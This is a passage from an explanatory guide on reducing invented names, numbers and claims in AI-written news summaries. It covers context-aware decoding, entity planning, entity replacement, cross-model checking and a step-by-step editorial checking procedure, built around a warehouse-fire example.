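*Context-aware decoding* addresses associations that override the source. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at each step, once with the source and once without it, and favour the tokens that the source makes more likely:

$$\tilde p(w)\;\propto\;p(w\mid\text{source and text so far})\left(\frac{p(w\mid\text{source and text so far})}{p(w\mid\text{text so far})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

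The logarithm of the fraction is the log ratio that can flag invented names. Here α sets how much it counts, and zero gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the model has a strong association between warehouse fires and Bradford, and α is 0.5:

| Next token | With the source | Without it | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 × √4 = 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Bradford | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 × √0.75 = 0.39 | 0.30 |
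| Yorkshire | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 × √0.5 = 0.11 | 0.08 |

Ordinary decoding that takes the likeliest token would write "Bradford", while the adjusted probabilities give "Leeds".

The method doesn't help with John Barker, because the score of "John" doesn't change when the word is equally likely with and without the source. It also strengthens semantic leakage. The word "batteries" made "an electric-car company" 15 times more likely as the owner of the warehouse, so the method would multiply that phrase's score by √15, or almost four.

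The decoder can also select a very unlikely word. If a word's probability is one in a thousand with the source but one in a hundred million without it, an α of 1 multiplies its score by 100,000. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends limiting the choice to words that are already reasonably probable with the source.

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding with eight models on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and all of them improved. For Meta's LLaMA-30B, an automatic factuality score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. In one example, ordinary decoding described the Irish actor Lally as an 82-year-old "Westminister actor". Neither detail was in the article, and context-aware decoding left out both. The researchers did not report human ratings of the summaries or how much the summaries copied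 from the articles.

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out that the two runs also roughly double the computation. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticises the method's assumption that the source is reliable. The assumption is reasonable for a summary of a checked article, but if an assistant retrieved an outdated casualty figure, the method would make it more likely to repeat that figure.

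In newer tests, context-aware decoding sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died and gave it a passage that named Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly with ordinary decoding, but with context-aware decoding it answered Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

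Their alternative chooses between the two predictions at each step. If the two are similar and the prediction made without the source is confident, it uses that prediction. Otherwise it uses the prediction made with the source, unless that prediction is uncertain, in which case it mixes the two. Mixing happened for about 1% to 2% of tokens. The method did better than the older ones on most question-answering tests and scored highest on an automatic check of dialogue summaries. When Tao and Agrawal removed the mixing step in a small test, the results hardly changed, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right prediction.

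### Comparing systems that copy equally

Many of these methods can raise a faithfulness score just by making the model copy more. To test for this, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, sorted Gigaword's training examples into four groups by coverage, the share of a summary's words copied from the source, and trained BART separately on each group. None of the four models used a method for improving faithfulness, so together they show how faithful a summary becomes through copying alone.

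Three annotators judged each model's summaries of 200 articles. From the group that copied least to the group that copied most, coverage was 50%, 61%, 74% and 87%, and faithfulness was 72%, 80%, 87% and 89%. Straight lines between these points give the expected faithfulness at any level of coverage, shown in the last column:

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Expected at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
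| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training only on words that a checker accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation was almost four points more faithful than ordinary BART, but it also copied more. Its score was 0.6 points below the score expected for that amount of copying, a difference too small to matter with 200 articles. Only the *selector* scored higher than expected. It generates a summary with each of the four models, keeps those that a retrained version of FactCC accepts, and picks the one that copies least.

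The same test can work for a current model without retraining. An engineer can instruct the unmodified model to stay close to the source's wording, then to use more and more of its own words, and measure coverage and faithfulness each time. A new method should be more faithful than the unmodified model at the same coverage.

### Tests on current models

Most of the evidence comes from models that are now old:

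| Method | Cause it addresses | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unsupported examples | Training summaries with unsupported facts | BART and PEGASUS |
| Loss truncation | Training summaries with unsupported facts | A recurrent network, BART and Flan-T5 |
| Training on corrupted summaries | Invented names and numbers | A correction model for BART and earlier summarisers |
| Rewarding faithfulness | Rewards for guessing | BART in 2025; small reasoning models in 2026 |
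| Blocking repeated phrases | Loops | Models from 2019 with up to 1.4 billion parameters |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | Random choice of a wrong word | Models from 2022 with up to 530 billion parameters |
| Context-aware decoding | Associations that override the source | LLaMA and others in 2023; Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 in 2026 |

None of these tests used a leading commercial model from late 2026. Tao and Agrawal included GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 in part of their study, and unhelpful passages made these models' answers worse too. But Tao and Agrawal couldn't apply context-aware decoding to these models, because OpenAI's interface does not provide the token scores the method needs.

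Some models that describe images use methods related to context-aware decoding, but *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that these methods' reported gains on a popular test were misleading. A newsroom that wants to try context-aware decoding on a recent open model should therefore first compare it with ordinary decoding on its own stories and have people mark the errors.

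## Supplying facts, correcting drafts and checking before publication

Most newsrooms use a commercial assistant that they can't retrain, but they control what goes into its prompt and what happens to the draft. Preventing errors through the prompt takes the least work, because nobody has to correct an invented name that never reaches the draft.

### Supplying documents

A model has less to invent when its prompt contains facts about the event. In the Stanford-led test, chatbots were much less accurate with web search turned off. The retrieved documents have to describe the right event, though. FactGen's retriever supplied sentences about other events, which added names but no facts about the story.

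A reporter covering the warehouse fire would do better to paste in their own notes and the fire service's statement than to let an assistant search. The reporter knows where this material came from and how old it is, and supplying it avoids failed searches, which caused most of the chatbots' errors in the Stanford-led test.

A model given a wrong or outdated document usually writes a wrong report. Adding a newer document helps only if the model can identify it as newer. The reporter should therefore date each document and ask the model to list any conflicts instead of resolving them.

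A partly relevant document can make a model more willing to answer without giving it the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. Models did better when the text was sufficient, though they still got many questions right when it wasn't. But every model also gave many wrong answers when it should have declined, and models declined less often with retrieved text than without it.

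### Listing the names and numbers first

*Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* describes a summariser that lists the names, dates and numbers it will use before it writes. During training, the researchers put this list, called an *entity chain*, in front of each reference summary. For an article *d*, a chain *c* and a summary *s*, the model learns

$$P(c,s\mid d)=P(c\mid d)\;P(s\mid c,d)$$

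The second factor depends on the chain, so changing the chain changes the summary. A program deletes every entry, or part of an entry, that isn't in the article, and the model then writes the summary from what is left.

The chain for the warehouse output would be "Forty | Tuesday | Bradford | John Barker". The program would cut it to "Forty | Tuesday", and the model might then write "Forty firefighters were hurt on Tuesday in a warehouse fire". The cut removes Bradford and Barker but keeps "forty", because the source contains that number.

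The researchers tested the method on XSum. They reported results separately for articles whose reference summaries used only names, dates and numbers found in the article, and for the rest. Annotators rated faithfulness from 1 to 5 on 50 articles from each group.

| Version | Entity precision, reference fully covered | Faithfulness rating | Entity precision, other articles | Faithfulness rating |
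|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PEGASUS | 0.800 | 4.20 | 0.361 | 3.15 |
| With planning | 0.751 | 4.13 | 0.357 | 3.31 |
| With planning and deletion | 0.943 | 4.09 | 0.746 | 3.53 |
| The same, trained on filtered examples | 0.943 | 4.41 | 0.826 | 3.85 |

Planning alone did little, because a model that has learned to invent names also puts them in its plan. Deleting entries from the plan raised entity precision a lot, but the program chooses what to delete by almost the same rule that entity precision uses, so a large rise was likely. The annotators saw a smaller gain on the harder articles and none on the easier ones, unless the model had also learned from filtered data. Precision stayed below 1 because nothing forces the model to keep to its plan.

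A chain can't control details that contain no name, date or number. In one example, the model planned to report that Walsall, an English football club, had signed "Liam Leahy" on a two-year deal. The program deleted "Liam" and "two" from the chain, and the new summary said that Leahy had joined "on a free transfer", a phrase the chain could neither supply nor rule out. The deletion also removed a correct detail, since the BBC's own sentence gave a two-year contract.

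These results come from a model trained to plan, so they don't show how well a current assistant would follow a list in its prompt. A reporter can still write one, and can improve on the chain by stating what each item refers to:

> Write no more than 40 words, using only these facts. Injured: three firefighters. Staff: forty, who had already left. Place: a warehouse in Leeds. Time: Tuesday night. Origin: a store of batteries, according to the fire service. Named people: none. Quotations: none. If a detail is missing, leave it out. Do not use quotation marks.

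The labels "injured" and "staff" address the error that remained after deletion. Writing "none" for people and quotations tells the model that the reporter hasn't forgotten them.

### Telling the model to use only the source

Instructions such as "using only these facts" are easy to add, but models don't follow them reliably. Vectara's leaderboard prompt includes one, and several leading models still had hallucination rates above 10%.

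A small test on video went worse. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, asked language models to summarise animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised two clips five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral and not to speculate or invent facts. Twelve of the 20 summaries still added material, including extra pedestrians and vehicles, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

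The researchers used only one prompt, so we don't know whether the summaries would have been worse without the instructions. The models may also have had trouble interpreting the video, which wouldn't affect a summary of a text. And the prompt asked for at least 300 words about a 25-second clip, which probably encouraged padding. A newsroom can avoid that by setting a maximum length and no minimum.

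Permission to decline also has limits. DeepSeek-V3 had it and still gave wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. Permission may work better in a news report, where the model can leave out a missing name and still finish the task, but none of these studies tested that. An editor could test it by running 50 old stories with and without the instruction, then counting both the unsupported claims and the important facts left out, since a model could avoid unsupported claims by writing almost nothing.

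### Replacing suspect names and numbers

Once there is a draft, a program can try to repair it. The method from Chen and colleagues, *contrast candidate generation and selection*, works in four steps:

1. A program finds the names, dates and numbers in the summary and labels each by type, such as person or place.
2. It marks those that don't appear in the article in a similar form.
3. It makes new versions of the summary by replacing each marked item with items of the same type from the article.
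4. The classifier trained on corrupted summaries scores all the versions and the original. The one with the highest score becomes the final summary.

In the warehouse sentence, the program would mark "Bradford" and correctly replace it with "Leeds", the only other place available. It would not mark "Forty", which appears in the source. It would mark "John Barker" but leave the name in, because it would find no person to replace it with.

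The result could be worse with a longer source. Suppose the article also quoted a neighbour, Priya Shah, who had seen the smoke. One candidate would then read "fire chief Priya Shah said". If the classifier chose it, an extrinsic error would become an intrinsic one, because Shah is in the source but isn't the fire chief.

This helps explain why many of the changed summaries contained new intrinsic errors. More of them were faithful overall, but the method changed only 13.3% of BART's summaries, so the improvement across the whole set is about five percentage points. The method also replaced some correct details. In one summary, it changed the number of arrested fugitives from "three" to "two". A reader could work out from the article that three was correct, but the article never used the word.

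The method may also help less with better models. Among the summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled, the classifier found 57% to 62% of the hallucinated ones from the three models without pretraining, but only 38% of those from the pretrained BertS2S. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because fewer of the pretrained model's errors involve names and numbers.

In news, deleting an unsupported detail is safer than replacing it. A program can still suggest replacements, as long as an editor sees the source sentence beside each one.

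### Checking a draft with several models

A newsroom can also have other companies' models check the draft. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, August 2026) describes such a system. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus extracts up to ten claims from a summary and writes a search query for each. The system then collects the first 2,000 characters of the source article, the openings of three Wikipedia articles and five web search results.

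Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, read this evidence and rate each claim from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (fully contradicted). If $\lambda_{i,1}$ and $\lambda_{i,2}$ are their ratings for claim *i*, the scores for the claim and for the whole summary are

$$s_i=\frac{\lambda_{i,1}+\lambda_{i,2}}{2},\qquad H=\max_i s_i$$

Taking the maximum for *H* prevents several correct claims from offsetting one bad error. If *H* is above 0.5, Qwen-Plus rewrites the flagged claims, changing as few words as possible. The system repeats this up to three times.

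Xie and Ni tested the system on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a small planted error such as a changed name, date or number. It left the 43 faithful summaries unchanged but barely improved the other 57, whose factuality score rose from 67 to 69 out of 100. The score for the whole set rose from 81 to 82. The system used Qwen-Plus, which also produced these scores, so the model was partly evaluating its own output. When the researchers replaced Qwen-Plus with a Llama model, the system made no edits at all.

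A separate entailment checker gives a rough idea of how many errors the system fixed. Its average score was 84 for the faithful summaries and rose from 21 to 25 for the 57 faulty ones after correction. Fully repairing about four of the 57 would raise the average by that much.

The human ratings are hard to reconcile with so few repairs. Three evaluators compared 50 summaries before and after correction, and the average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. Moving four summaries from the lowest rating to the highest would raise the average by only 0.32. Xie and Ni also report beating an earlier correction method that scored 60, but they took that figure from another paper. The summaries in their own test scored 81 before any correction, so the two sets of scores don't seem comparable.

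The scoring rule probably explains some of the missed errors. If one model rates a claim 0.9 and the other rates it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the claim passes. The rule also tests for contradiction, and nothing in the warehouse source contradicts the name John Barker. The name would pass if both models rated it 0.5.

Models can also make the same mistakes. If two models each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors will get past both, but if they miss the same ones, the second model adds nothing. Xie and Ni warn that models from one family may agree on the same unsupported claims, so they chose models from different companies. Those models may still make the same mistakes, because they may have learned from much of the same text and here they also read the same evidence. An outdated web page, for example, could mislead both.

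A newsroom can have people label the errors in a sample of drafts, then count how many both models miss. When either model flags a passage, a person should check it and make any edits. This produces more false alarms but lets fewer errors through.

### Reading the source before the summary

A wrong summary can also mislead the person who checks it. In the second part of their study, Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested whether one could change people's memory of something they had seen. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that 331 people watched one of the car clips, read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later, and then had to recall whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign, which is slightly worse than guessing.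 Telling people that AI had written the summary did not protect them.

The researchers had planted the wrong sign in AI-written summaries, so the experiment shows the effect of one plausible error, not how often models make such errors. SmarterArticles notes that 96.6% of participants remembered whether the scene took place by day or at night, so they hadn't simply forgotten the clip.

An earlier experiment found a weaker effect. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article, followed by a summary, a conversation with a chatbot or nothing. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, a misleading conversation significantly increased false memories but a misleading summary did not. However, each of the five groups had only about 36 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

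Active checking helps only partly. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. Their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), states that errors in the report distorted people's memory of the incident, and that actively reviewing the report partly protected them.

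Being sceptical may not be enough either. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews mostly said they trusted the reviews more. Yet the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as people recognised.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller and Pierri (2026) had about 900 people answer questions about videos, some with an AI assistant. The assistant raised accuracy by 27% to 35% among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, and by 3% to 7% among those who had. An assistant designed to give false answers lowered accuracy by up to 32%.

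An editor has an advantage over the people in the memory experiments, because the source is still there to consult. The safest order is to read it first and keep it open while checking the draft:

1. Before opening the draft, read the source and note what happened, to whom, where and when. These notes will reveal omissions such as the missing collision, which no check of the draft's own words can find.
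2. Match every quotation word for word with a recording or the original text, and confirm who said it. If the text is an automatic transcript, listen to the recording as well.
3. Trace every name and number to a sentence in the source, and read what it refers to there.
4. Compare the remaining claims with the source, especially verbs, causes and attributions.
5. Confirm anything that may have changed since the source was written.

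### The warehouse sentence, step by step

Suppose a reporter gave the model the list of facts and the instructions, but it wrote the faulty sentence anyway. If each later step works as intended, the draft changes as follows:

| Step | Draft after the step | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's draft | Forty firefighters were hurt on Tuesday when batteries caught fire at a Bradford warehouse, fire chief John Barker said. | Number, city, name |
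| Entity replacement | Forty firefighters were hurt on Tuesday when batteries caught fire at a **Leeds** warehouse, fire chief John Barker said. | Number, name |
| Check by two models | **Three** firefighters were hurt on Tuesday when batteries caught fire at a Leeds warehouse, fire chief John Barker said. | Name |
| Quotation search | No change, because the sentence has no quotation marks | Name |
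| Tracing names and numbers | Three firefighters were hurt on Tuesday when batteries caught fire at a Leeds warehouse, **the fire service** said. | Attribution |
| Comparing the remaining claims | Three firefighters were hurt in a fire at a Leeds warehouse on Tuesday night. **The fire service said it began in a store of batteries.** | Nothing |

The attribution error is easy to miss. In the source, the fire service says only where the fire began, and the report itself gives the number of injured. Replacing Barker with "the fire service" therefore removes the invented person but attributes that number to an organization that may not have given it.

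Either automatic correction can fail, and Xie and Ni's results suggest that the second often would. The editor would still find "forty" and "Bradford" when tracing names and numbers. The final version agrees with the source, but the source describes Tuesday night, so the editor should call the fire service before publication to ask whether the number of injured has changed.
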